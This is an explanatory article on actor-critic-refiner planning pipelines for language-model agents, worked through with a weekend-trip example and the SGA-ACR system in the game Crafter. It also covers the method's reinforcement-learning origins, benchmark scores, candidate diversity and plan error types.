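# Actor-critic-refiner pipelines for planning by language-model agents

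## What the actor, critic and refiner are, and where the idea comes from

An actor-critic-refiner pipeline is a method of planning with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It divides the work among separate model calls. The actor writes several candidate plans for the same situation, the critic judges and ranks them, and the refiner revises the best one if necessary. The agent acts on the plan only after these steps. Most parts of the method are older than the version described here, which follows *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025). That paper used it to guide a player through Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft.

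### Agents, plans and valid plans

A language-model agent is a language model that acts on an environment through tools or commands and sees the results. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's state at step t as a history containing the instructions, the task, and every action so far, each followed by the resulting observation. The model produces its next action from that history, the environment returns an observation, and both are added to the history. The episode stops when the agent takes a finishing action or runs out of steps. For an agent that arranges travel, an action might be a flight search and the observation a list of fares.

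Suppose a traveller asks such an agent to plan a weekend trip that leaves on Saturday, returns on Monday night, costs at most €600 and includes a visit to a particular museum. A plan is an ordered list of actions or subgoals, written before anyone carries it out, such as fly out, check in, see the museum and fly home. A subgoal is an intermediate result, such as having a room for Saturday and Sunday night, that may take several actions to reach. A precondition is a fact that must hold before a step can go ahead. The preconditions for the museum visit include the museum being open and the traveller being in town. A plan is valid if the traveller could carry out every step in order and would end up with the trip they asked for.

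A plan is valid only if it satisfies every constraint, which makes valid plans hard to produce. On TravelPlanner, a widely used trip-planning benchmark, an itinerary must satisfy 13 constraints to pass (*HiMAP-Travel*, 2026). A planner that met each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would produce a valid itinerary only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

In tests, models also meet most individual requirements but get far fewer whole plans right. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, met all the customer's personal requirements on 83.3% of travel tasks and averaged 88.5% on eight kinds of commonsense check, but only 35.0% of its itineraries were right in every respect. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5.6 on different trips and found that it produced fully correct plans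 for 46.2% of the tasks that had a solution. Its main weakness was meeting needs the traveller had not stated, such as facilities for children; it passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time. Stronger models have come out since both tests and may score higher.

### From one call to three

The simplest planner asks a model for a plan and accepts it without an outside check. Fan and colleagues argue that a model that writes, judges and repairs its own plans amplifies its biases and seldom exposes its errors. In the travel example, a model that has the museum's opening hours wrong may schedule the visit for a day when the museum is closed, then miss the mistake because it checks the schedule against the same wrong hours. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives some evidence of leniency in self-review: when ChatGPT reviewed its own answers to maths problems,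 its feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases.

The three-stage answer runs as follows, where k is the number of candidates:

**situation → k candidate plans → critique of each, ranking, refinement flag → final plan**

Take k = 3 for the weekend away, and allow €110 in each plan for meals and the museum.

- Plan A has a €180 flight and two nights at €170. Every item is reasonable, but the total is €630.
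- Plan B has a €120 flight and two nights at €130, which comes to €490. The flight lands at 23:50 and the hotel's front desk closes at 22:00.
- Plan C has the €180 flight and the €130 hotel, €550 in all. It puts the museum on Monday, when the museum is closed.

The critic compares all three plans with the request and describes the fault in each. It ranks C first because C needs the smallest repair. It also outputs a refinement flag, a yes or no on whether the top-ranked plan needs revision. Here the flag is yes, so the refiner moves the museum to Sunday. If the flag had been no, plan C would have gone forward without a call to the refiner. In the version by Fan and colleagues, the refiner receives all the candidates and critiques, so it can also borrow a good step from a lower-ranked plan.

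The three calls can all use the same model. Fan and colleagues ran every stage on Qwen3-8B, a small model, so a mistake about opening hours could survive all of them. Separate calls change the task and the information the model receives. The critic's only task is to find faults, and its prompt places rival plans side by side and can include facts missing from the actor's prompt. In the example, the critic catches the Monday visit only if it has the right opening hours.

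The schema also assumes that a valid plan exists. Of the 800 tasks that Qi and colleagues built, 267 have none, for example because no route exists or the budget cannot cover the trip. The correct response to those tasks is to refuse and explain why. A ranking always puts some plan first, even if all of them are bad, and a yes-or-no flag about revision cannot indicate that the task is impossible, so a designer who wants the system to refuse has to add that option.

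### Actor and critic in reinforcement learning

The first two names come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial, error and reward. There the actor is a policy, π_θ(a | s), a rule with adjustable parameters θ that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The critic is a learned value function V(s), an estimate of the total reward still to come from state s if the actor carries on as it does now. In a common version, the critic's estimate supplies a training signal after each action:

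δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the critic valued the old state at 5, the action earned no reward, and the new state has a value of 8. With γ = 1, δ is +3, so the result was better than predicted. The learning algorithm then adjusts θ to make that action more likely in that state, whereas a negative δ would make it less likely. The algorithm also uses δ to correct the critic, whose estimate of 5 was evidently too low.

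Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, argue for combining an actor and a critic because each has weaknesses alone. Actor-only methods use simulation to estimate how to adjust the policy. These estimates can be very noisy, and each time the policy changes, the method makes a new estimate without using the previous one. Critic-only methods may learn a good value function and still produce a poor policy. When the two are combined, the critic learns from accumulated experience, and the actor uses what the critic has learned to improve the policy. In their algorithms, the actor changes more slowly than the critic so that the critic's estimates can keep up with the changing policy.

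In a planning pipeline, as in reinforcement learning, the critic evaluates what the actor produces, but most other things differ. The language-model critic writes a judgement while the system is running, the refiner reads it, and the models' weights (their learned parameters) need not change. An actor that schedules a visit to a closed museum today will therefore do so again tomorrow, unless someone saves the critique and adds it to the next prompt. Rewards keep correcting a reinforcement-learning critic on the task it judges, but a language model that has only been told to criticise has had no such correction, so the quality of its judgements depends on its general knowledge and the facts in its prompt. A trained policy can also run without its critic, whereas the pipeline needs one every time it plans.

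Researchers use the term "actor-critic" loosely. Sun, Cai and Kok (2026), in *Talk Less, Verify More*, apply it to a loop without learning, in which one model writes candidate database queries, another scores them, and the best goes back to the first model for correction until the score is high enough or stops rising. By contrast, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) keeps the classical arrangement, with a language model as the critic. The model reasons in text, then rates the likelihood of success as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training uses that number as the value estimate.

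Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to joining the two traditions in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, which has all three roles and also updates the actor's weights. They argue that a single number puts many kinds of failure on one scale and gives a language model little idea of how to improve. Their critic instead explains in words why an action is good or bad, a refinement step uses the explanation to rewrite the action, and training shifts the actor's weights towards the rewritten version. Others train only the critic, including Polezhaev and colleagues and Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*. *Critique-RL* has no separate refiner; the actor revises its own answer after reading the critique.

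### Ancestors of the three-stage form

The oldest related method is generate-and-test, which dates from the early decades of artificial intelligence. One part of a program proposes a solution, another accepts or rejects it, and the cycle repeats until a solution passes. In its simplest form, the test returns only yes or no, so it rejects a plan with one wrong museum visit just as it rejects a hopeless one. Three methods published in 2023 used language models in both roles and replaced the yes-or-no verdict with more informative feedback.

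In Self-Refine, a single model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and rewrites it, with a different prompt for each job. The feedback and rewriting continue for up to four rounds or until the feedback indicates that no more work is needed. That stopping condition is a forerunner of the refinement flag. Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. On maths, where the model rarely noticed its errors, GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. Self-Refine has no rival drafts to rank, and a poor first idea tends to stay in place while the details improve.

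*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) already has three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes down what went wrong. The actor reads these notes from memory on its next try, so the system improves between attempts without changing its weights. An agent built this way on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with up to twelve trials. But because the critique comes after the attempt, the method needs an environment it can reset, such as ALFWorld. It doesn't suit tasks with irreversible actions, such as buying a non-refundable airline ticket.

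*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added competition between candidate steps. It was inspired by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who from the 1950s described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. The model proposes several next steps, then scores each one or votes among them, and a search procedure extends the most promising. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the games when it reasoned in a single pass and 74% with the tree search. However, the evaluator's scores and votes only guide the search, and the standard method has no stage that revises the winner using a written critique.

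Yao and colleagues also compared selection with revision, with different results on different tasks. In the Game of 24, revising one answer up to ten times, with a signal each time the equation was wrong, solved 27% of games, far fewer than the tree search did. In a creative-writing task, where GPT-4 graded passages for coherence out of 10, revising a single draft scored 7.67 and the tree search 7.56, too small a difference to mean much. Revising the tree search's output scored highest, at 7.91. These results are for one model in May 2023, on puzzles and short passages, and the methods used different amounts of computation. They still give a reason to want both selection and revision, because selection helps most when the first idea often fails, revision helps most when the draft is sound but flawed, and a planner cannot always know in advance which is true.

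### Planning the whole task or only the next step

An agent can plan the whole task before it acts, or it can choose one step, look at the result, and choose again. The best-known step-by-step method is ReAct, from 2022. Hong and colleagues describe each output of the model as a thought followed by an action, with only the action affecting the environment. The two approaches overlap, because a whole-task planner usually has to look things up first. In the *DeepPlanning* tests, agents could make up to 400 tool calls on a task before producing an itinerary. But searching for fares doesn't commit anyone to a booking, and the choice of approach matters most for steps that are hard to undo.

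A whole plan lets someone check the total before any money is spent. Choosing step by step makes it harder to stay within budget. According to *HiMAP-Travel*, budget constraints account for 45% of ReAct's failures on TravelPlanner, and the days of departure and return typically take 40–50% of the money, so a daily allowance that looks sensible on the first morning is already wrong. But a whole plan relies on what the agent knew when it wrote the plan. If the flight has since sold out, the rest of the itinerary may no longer work, whereas an agent that chooses as it goes can respond to the change.

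The two approaches also differ in what the critic judges. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that a single step is often hard to call right or wrong, because an action that seems to achieve nothing may give the agent information. Their critic gives advice during a task, when the agent asks for it. A critic that judges a plan of several steps can check their order, preconditions and total cost before the agent carries out any of them.

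Fan and colleagues use plans of intermediate length. Their pipeline writes a plan of three subgoals and replaces it at fixed intervals, or sooner if the player has achieved all three. The plan is long enough for the critic to notice a step that is out of order, but short enough that little planning is wasted if a threat such as a zombie interrupts it.

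## One complete system, from observation to final plan

Fan and colleagues published SGA-ACR (Subgoal Graph-Augmented Actor-Critic-Refiner) in November 2025 with its full prompts and several logs of its output, so a reader can follow a plan from the first observation to the final revision. The language models in SGA-ACR write plans for the game agent, a much smaller neural network that learns by reinforcement learning. The game agent takes the screen and the current plan as input and chooses every move.

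### The game and its score

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a research game similar to Minecraft but simpler and faster. Each game uses a new random map of 64 × 64 squares, with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees only the 9 × 7 squares around it and has 17 actions, such as moving, placing a table or using whatever is in front of it. It has to eat, drink and sleep while zombies and skeletons attack it. The game ends when the player's health runs out or after 10,000 steps.

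The player can unlock 22 achievements. Some, such as collecting wood, need no tools, while others require a long chain of earlier steps. To collect a diamond, the player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal and iron and has to be made near a table and a furnace. Making the furnace requires stone, and mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. The player gets a reward of 1 the first time they unlock each achievement in a game, and gains or loses 0.1 for each health point gained or lost.

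Researchers usually compare agents by a separate score:

S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the player unlocked achievement i. The formula is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each percentage so that a single zero does not reduce the whole score to zero. Gains on rare achievements raise the score most. For an agent with a score of 17.6, going from no diamonds to a diamond in 1% of games adds about 0.6 points, whereas going from 90% to 95% on collecting wood adds about 0.05. A score of 30 therefore doesn't mean that the agent unlocks 30% of the achievements. Hafner recorded 100 games by five human experts, who scored 50.5. They collected a diamond in only 12% of games and ate a plant they had grown in 8%.

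### What the planner knows before the game starts

SGA-ACR begins with an offline stage. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, text from Hafner's paper and part of the game's source code. The model extracted from them a subgoal graph and notes on the things a player can encounter.

The subgoal graph, G, has 22 subgoals, which match the achievements except that "sleep" replaces "wake up". Each subgoal has a name, a description, preconditions and postconditions, which are the changes that show the player has achieved it. Edges run from each prerequisite to the subgoals that depend on it. AND-edges mean the player needs every prerequisite, so making a wooden sword requires collecting wood and placing a table. OR-edges mean the player needs only one, so a wooden, stone or iron sword is enough preparation for fighting a zombie.

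A program writes the graph out as text for the prompts, starting with the subgoals that have no prerequisites. Fan and colleagues compared the graph with the game's rules and judged the two consistent. For iron tools, however, the text lists wood, coal, iron and a furnace but omits the nearby table that Hafner lists as a requirement. A player who has reached iron must already have placed a table to make the first pickaxe, but that table may now be far away. The text gives the order of the subgoals but leaves out distances and quantities.

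The notes cover each kind of entity e, such as a tree or a zombie:

K(e) = {name, type, description, related subgoals}

The notes include 86% of the game's entities and leave out arrows, paths and lava. Fan and colleagues think these omissions matter little for choosing subgoals. But falling into lava kills the player, so the game agent has to learn on its own to avoid it.

### The three calls

Each round of planning starts with a text description, o, of what the player sees, its condition and what it is carrying. A program looks up the visible entities in the notes, and the actor receives the description, the graph and the matching entries:

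(p₁, q₁), (p₂, q₂), (p₃, q₃) = Actor(o, G, K)

Each pᵢ is a candidate plan and each qᵢ is a one-sentence reason for it. The prompt requires three plans, each with three different subgoals from a permitted list, and includes the achievements the player has yet to unlock.

The program then looks up every subgoal v in the candidates:

D(v) = {name, description, preconditions, postconditions}

The critic receives these details along with everything the actor had and everything the actor wrote:

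(f₁, f₂, f₃), ranking, flag = Critic(o, G, K, D, all pᵢ, all qᵢ)

Each critique fᵢ makes four points, one about each of the three subgoals and one about how well the plan serves the aim of unlocking as many achievements as possible. For each subgoal, the critic is prompted to check that it is on the permitted list, find its preconditions, compare them with the player's current state, and name anything missing. In the prompt, "valid" means that a subgoal is on the list, and "feasible" means that its preconditions hold. The critic then ranks the plans and sets the refinement flag.

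If the flag is no, the top-ranked plan becomes the final plan and the round ends after two calls. If it is yes, a third call follows:

p_final = Refiner(o, G, K, all pᵢ, all fᵢ, ranking)

The refiner does not receive the actor's reasons or the detailed entries in D, so it relies on the graph and the critiques for preconditions. It writes one or two sentences of analysis and then a plan of three subgoals. This plan goes directly to the game agent, and the critic does not review it.

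In the main experiments, all three stages use Qwen3-8B. They differ in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The actor runs at 0.6, which encourages variety among the candidates, the critic at 0.1 and the refiner at 0.2. Each reply is limited to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The system plans at least once every 100 game steps, so a training run of a million steps needs at least 10,000 rounds of planning, each with two or three model calls.

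### A plan that passes unchanged

Fan and colleagues print the output from three moments in one game. In case (a), the player can see a tree and some grass and has no pickaxe. The actor proposes:

- Plan A: collect wood, place a table, make a wooden sword.
- Plan B: collect stone, place a furnace, make a stone sword.
- Plan C: collect a sapling, plant it, eat the plant.

The critic finds every step of plans A and C feasible. It rejects the first step of plan B because the player has no pickaxe to mine stone. It ranks the plans A, C, B and sets the flag to no, so plan A goes to the game agent as the actor wrote it.

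Plan A is a sound choice because the player can gather wood by hand, and a wooden sword requires only a table and more wood. The critic's reasoning about the other two plans is weaker. It rates the stone sword in plan B as feasible on the grounds that the prerequisites, including stone, are met, which contradicts its earlier statement that the player cannot yet collect stone. It also misses a timing problem in plan C. According to Hafner, a sapling may take many hundreds of steps to ripen, but the system replaces its plan after 100. Neither mistake affected the outcome here, because plan A was better than plans B and C.

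### A plan that the refiner rewrites

By case (c), the player has a stone pickaxe, two swords, some stone and six pieces of coal. Iron and grass are in view, but the player has no wood, and no table or furnace is in place. The critic judged the three candidates as follows.

| Plan | First subgoal | Second subgoal | Third subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Collect iron: feasible | Make iron pickaxe: infeasible (no wood, iron or furnace yet) | Make iron sword: infeasible (no wood, iron or furnace yet) |
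| B | Collect sapling: feasible | Plant it: infeasible (no sapling yet) | Eat the plant: infeasible (no grown plant) |
| C | Make stone sword: infeasible (no wood or table) | Defeat zombie: feasible | Collect stone: feasible |

The actor had already written in its reason for plan A that the furnace and wood were missing. The critic still ranks plan A first, followed by C and B, even though the player could carry out two steps of plan C and only one of plan A. In its comments, the critic favours plan A because that plan leads towards long-term achievements. Ranking this way is defensible when a refiner comes next, since the most promising plan may be the most worth repairing. The critic also sets the flag to yes.

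The critic's verdict on plan B contradicts its verdict in case (a), where it judged the same three subgoals feasible in the same order. In case (a) it assumed that the player would have a sapling after collecting one, but in case (c) it considered only what the player was already carrying. The prompt partly supports both readings, since the critic is supposed to check that the steps follow a logical order and also to compare prerequisites with the current state. If prerequisites had to be met in the current state, even the good plan in case (a) would fail, because the player had not yet placed the table needed for the sword.

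The refiner's final plan is to defeat a skeleton, place a furnace and collect iron. According to its analysis, plan A skips prerequisites such as the furnace, and plans B and C do not lead towards the furnace or iron. This explains the furnace, which is the missing prerequisite, and the iron, which comes from plan A, but not the skeleton subgoal.

Nothing in the analysis explains why the new plan includes the skeleton, which appears in none of the candidates or critiques. The refiner could have argued that the player is armed and that defeating a skeleton is an achievement, but it didn't, so the log doesn't show whether there was a reason for the choice. The plan also leaves out wood, which the critic had listed as missing for both iron tools. The player could therefore achieve all three subgoals and still be unable to make an iron pickaxe. Collecting wood, placing a furnace and collecting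 iron would have supplied everything the critic found missing for that tool.

Even so, the revision helped. The critic had judged none of the three candidate plans feasible, but the player could probably carry out the final plan because it had a sword for the skeleton, stone for the furnace, and a pickaxe for the iron in view. The refiner replaced an ambitious plan with a more modest one that prepares for it, but did not fully explain why.

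### From the game back to the planner

A small text model turns the final plan into a list of numbers, which the game agent receives along with the image of the screen. The plan is only advice. The agent still chooses among all 17 actions and has to learn from experience how to carry out a subgoal. In one logged game, the plan included a wooden pickaxe and a wooden sword. The agent collected two pieces of wood for a table, a third for the pickaxe and a fourth for the sword, although the list of subgoals did not give these quantities.

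A subgoal tracker, an ordinary program with fixed rules, monitors the agent's progress. At each step, it compares the new text description with the previous one and lists the differences, such as one more piece of wood or a new table. If the differences match the postconditions of a subgoal in the current plan, the tracker marks that subgoal as achieved.

The tracker then pays the game agent an extra reward:

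r′ = 0.2 × (number of subgoals in the current plan just achieved for the first time)

The agent therefore earns at most 0.6 for completing a plan, compared with 1 from the game for a new achievement. Rewarding only the first completion of each subgoal discourages the agent from repeating one, such as collecting wood, although a later plan can reward the same subgoal again. Subgoal rewards give the agent something to learn from sooner, which helps because the game's own rewards may be far off. Training discounts future rewards by 5% per step, so a reward 100 steps away has only about 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one.

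The tracker also keeps a success rate for each subgoal:

success rate = times achieved ÷ times planned

If 200 plans have included a stone pickaxe and the agent has made one 50 times, the rate is 25%. These rates appear beside the subgoals in the text of the graph, so the language models can favour subgoals the agent can already achieve and move on to harder ones as it improves. But a rate does not distinguish between failures because the agent lacked the skill, the plan left out a prerequisite, or the 100 steps ran out. Poor planning can therefore make a subgoal look harder than it is and lead the planner to avoid it.

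Fan and colleagues train the game agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent's value function, V(s, g), is a critic in the older, reinforcement-learning sense. It depends on the current plan g as well as the state s, but it isn't used to rank the candidate plans. The critic in the planning pipeline is Qwen3-8B with fixed weights, which doesn't receive the value function's estimates. The language models get information about the agent's progress only through their prompts.

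### How well the system played

After 5 million steps of training, SGA-ACR scored 29.6. The nearest comparable methods, which also use a language model to guide a reinforcement-learning agent, were Causal-aware LLMs at 27.7 and AdaRefiner at 26.8. Fan and colleagues ran all three with Qwen3-8B. SGA-ACR led Causal-aware LLMs by 1.9 points, not far above the standard deviations of the two results (1.1 and 1.4 points). The lead was clearer after 1 million steps, when SGA-ACR scored 17.6, AdaRefiner 14.3 and Causal-aware LLMs 13.2.

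SGA-ACR came closer to the human experts on reward (13.3 against 14.3) than on score (29.6 against 50.5). Reward roughly counts the achievements in a game, so an agent can get a fairly high reward from common ones, while the score depends heavily on rare ones such as making iron tools. Both figures measure how well the game agent plays after training with the planner's advice. They are indirect evidence about the plans, because an agent can ignore a bad plan or fail to carry out a good one.

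Fan and colleagues also tried versions of Qwen3 with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. SGA-ACR performed about the same at every size, while the two methods it was compared with improved with larger models. They attribute this to the graph and the division of labour, which leave less for the model to work out. If so, SGA-ACR is most useful with small models, and its advantage shrinks as models get better.

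The rival methods scored higher in their own papers. *Causal-aware Large Language Models* (2025) reports 33.6 for its method after 5 million steps, above the best result for SGA-ACR. Its tests used Llama-3-8B, which is about the same size as Qwen3-8B, and also measured success during training, so neither model size nor the stage of measurement obviously explains the gap. *AdaRefiner* (2023) reports 28.2 for its method, but it used GPT-4 as the main planner and took its scores from 500 games played after training.

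| Method and source of the figure | Language model in the planner | Score at 1 million steps | Score at 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA-ACR, Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 17.6 | 29.6 |
| Causal-aware LLMs, Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 27.7 |
| Causal-aware LLMs, original paper | Llama-3-8B | 18.9 | 33.6 |
| AdaRefiner, Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 14.3 | 26.8 |
| AdaRefiner, original paper | GPT-4 with Llama2-7B | 15.8 | 28.2 |

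A later comparison also puts Causal-aware LLMs above 30. *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested both rivals on Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter. After 5 million steps, Causal-aware LLMs scored 31.8 and AdaRefiner 28.5, while the paper's own method, which trains the planner on records of past play, scored 34.9. The paper cites SGA-ACR but does not test it. Because these scores come from different software and models than SGA-ACR's, they do not prove that SGA-ACR is worse than Causal-aware LLMs, but they cast doubt on SGA-ACR's first-place ranking.

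Fan and colleagues took some of the other baseline scores from earlier publications, which they say they did where a method had no public code. Their scores for three methods that let GPT-4 play directly are identical to those in *AdaRefiner* (2023). One of these methods, SPRING, gives GPT-4 the text of a paper about the game and scored 27.3 without reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between 27.3 and 29.6 comes from the planning method, because the two systems use different models and only one trained on the game.

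Methods with no language model have also done better. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) trains an agent to predict which achievement it will unlock next. That agent scored 21.8 after 1 million steps, compared with 17.6 for SGA-ACR. Fan and colleagues compare SGA-ACR with that paper's simpler PPO baseline but not with its main method. Burchi and Timofte (2025) report in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* that an agent that learns to simulate the game reached 58.1 after 10 million steps. They describe it as the first method to surpass the human experts within that many steps. Their score comes from games played after training, so it leaves out the agent's early failures.

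SGA-ACR also has information that these agents lack. Under Hafner's protocol, an agent receives only images and has to learn to read its inventory from them. SGA-ACR's planner gets the inventory as text, along with a graph of the game's rules drawn from the paper and code. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that needing such detailed information in advance is a notable limitation, and suggest that a future system could learn the graph by playing.

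All of these results come from one game, Crafter, in which 22 subgoals and a page of rules cover nearly everything a planner has to consider. *CrafterDojo* (2025) compares Crafter's role to that of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to check image-recognition methods quickly before trying them on harder problems. A planner for the weekend trip would have no complete graph to consult, and it could not improve its success rates by trial and error over thousands of bookings.

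## The actor: generating candidate plans

The actor's plans must be in a form the later stages can check, use only actions that exist, and differ enough to be worth comparing.

### Plans that the later stages can check

The SGA-ACR prompt requires each plan on its own line, with a label and three subgoal names in angle brackets, then a one-sentence reason and nothing else. The names have to be exact because a program uses them to look up preconditions for the critic. If the actor wrote "get some timber" instead of "collect_wood", the lookup would fail.

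Plans that use tools, such as a fare search or a calculator, need more detail. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a summary of the strategy followed by an ordered list of tool calls, each with the tool's exact name, its inputs and the reason for using it. The model writes out the value of any input that comes from the request, and describes the source of any input that depends on an earlier step. In the trip plan, the hotel search might list the city by name and the check-in date as "the arrival date of the flight chosen in step 1". A critic can then check that every step will have the information it needs.

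A plan can follow the format and still refer to things that don't exist. In one logged example, a model had to compress some files and send them to a friend. Its plan included typing "Compress" into a context menu's search bar, which didn't exist. A program that only checks tool names against a list would accept this step, because the typing tool is real.

### Coverage

Coverage is the probability that at least one of the k candidates is valid. Suppose each candidate is valid with probability p, independently of the others. One candidate fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

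coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.4 and k = 3, coverage is 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, almost double the 0.4 for a single plan. A fourth candidate raises coverage to just 0.870, because it helps only when the first three all fail.

If the three candidates are identical, they succeed or fail together and coverage stays at 0.4. Coverage is higher than with independent candidates if the candidates tend to fail in different situations. Two candidates that are each valid 40% of the time, but never both at once, have a coverage of 0.8, compared with 0.64 for two independent ones.

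The formula also overstates coverage when tasks vary in difficulty. If p is 0.7 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, the average is still 0.4, but three independent candidates give coverage of 0.973 on the easier tasks and 0.271 on the harder ones, or 0.622 overall. Extra candidates don't help on a task with no valid plan, because p is zero.

Measurements from robot control show how large the gap can be. *PlanDiv* (2026) tests a model that controls a simulated robot using latent plans, which are internal representations rather than written lists. Each candidate started from the same state and ran for eight steps before a fixed policy finished the task. The first candidate succeeded in 76.2% of states. At least one of eight succeeded in 86.1% of states when all eight followed the same plan, and in 92.1% when they followed different plans. Four candidates with different plans reached 88.8%,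 more than eight with the same plan. If candidates were independent, the formula would give 99.7% for four and over 99.9% for eight. Real candidates fall short because states where one fails are often hard for the others too.

Coverage limits what a system can achieve by selection alone, since even a perfect critic cannot pick a valid plan from a set that has none. A refiner, however, can sometimes build a valid plan from several invalid ones.

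### Why one model's candidates resemble each other

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a probability distribution. Given the same prompt again, it starts from the same distribution, so it tends to produce small variations on the same plan and repeat the same factual errors. If the model has wrongly learned that a museum opens on Mondays, it may write three plans with different flights and hotels that all schedule the museum visit for Monday, and all three will fail.

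Researchers in automated planning defined the problem of producing varied plans before language models were used for it. *Polyscene* (2026) gives a version in which a planner looks for a set of at most k plans, each within a cost limit c, that either maximises a diversity score or reaches a required threshold. The score is often based on a distance between plans. For the trip, c would be €600. If the distance were based on flights and hotels, the three Monday plans would count as diverse, so the measure has to include the choices most likely to be wrong.

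### Ways to obtain different candidates

The actor in SGA-ACR lists all its plans in one call, so it can make each new plan differ from those already listed. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared this approach with drawing separate samples, using the same budget for each. Listing the answers in one call produced more diversity at comparable quality, as did asking for them one at a time while showing the model its earlier answers. The tests used chains of reasoning, so the result may not fully apply to agent plans.

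A single call may also return fewer plans than the designer wanted. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), planners could write up to four candidates. They averaged 3.35 over 15,598 episodes, and one model, Qwen3.6-35B, sometimes wrote none. Asking for a fixed number in the prompt should help, but a program still has to count the plans returned.

Making k separate calls avoids this problem, and the calls can run in parallel. Because no call sees the plans from the others, a candidate can't copy another's mistake, but it also can't use that plan to avoid repeating the mistake. Separate calls therefore work best when the model assigns similar probability to several reasonable plans, and worst when it assigns most of the probability to a wrong one.

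Designers can make separate samples more varied by raising the temperature, T. The model gives each possible next word a score z and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose one word determines the day of a museum visit, and at T = 1 the model gives Monday, when the museum is closed, a probability of 90% and Sunday 10%. At T = 2 the probabilities become 75% and 25%, and the chance that at least one of three samples picks Sunday rises from 27% to 58%. But if the model had favoured Sunday by the same margin, the higher temperature would have cut the chance of a correct day in any one plan from 90% to 75%. Temperature also affects every other word, including tool names and dates. Fan and colleagues did not compare their actor's temperature of 0.6 with other values.

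Different prompts can vary the plans in a more controlled way. One prompt might ask for the cheapest trip and another for the one with the most time in the city. *CIPHER* (2026), a system for data-science agents, divides its samples between a basic prompt and a paraphrase that also imposes a fixed structure on the plan. It can then convert each plan into a list of numbers that represents its content and use these lists to pick a varied subset. It starts with the two plans that are furthest apart, then repeatedly adds the plan furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. This removes near-copies but may also select plans that are unusual because they are bad.

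Using different models is the most direct way to avoid one model's mistakes, although models trained on similar text may share some of them. A weaker second model is worth adding only if the stronger one repeats itself a lot. Suppose the stronger model produces valid plans 40% of the time and the weaker one 20%. If their failures are independent, one plan from each gives a coverage of 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. That is better than two copies of the same plan from the stronger model (0.4) but worse than two independent plans from it (0.64).

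Asking for variety may lower the quality of the average candidate. After a million steps in Crafter, the game agent scored 14.0 when the system picked one of the actor's candidates at random, and 15.4 when a single call produced one plan. The difference is no larger than the standard deviation of either result, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a second or third choice usually being worse than the first. Extra candidates are useful only if a later stage can select the good ones.

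### How first drafts fail

The *Agent Planning Benchmark*, from June 2026, evaluates plans before they are executed. It has 4,209 cases across 22 domains, with text, images and video. In 1,109 of them, the model receives a request and a set of tools and must write the whole plan at once. The reference solutions for these average 12.5 steps. Another 900 cases ask only for the next one to three steps, given the results so far. The rest test how models handle irrelevant tools, broken tools and impossible tasks.

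Sun and colleagues sort the errors into six types, and one plan can contain several. The table gives an example of each type from the weekend trip and, for three of the twelve models tested, the percentage of whole plans that had that error.

| Error type | Example | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: misunderstood goal | Plans a business trip | 0.3 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| E2: incomplete plan | Leaves out the hotel | 2.9 | 33.5 | 26.3 |
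| E3: broken constraint | Costs €630 | 16.4 | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| E4: faulty logic | Books the hotel before choosing dates | 6.3 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| E5: misused tool | Uses a fare search to buy a ticket | 2.3 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| E6: hallucination | Calls a tool that doesn't exist | 3.8 | 9.3 | 32.8 |

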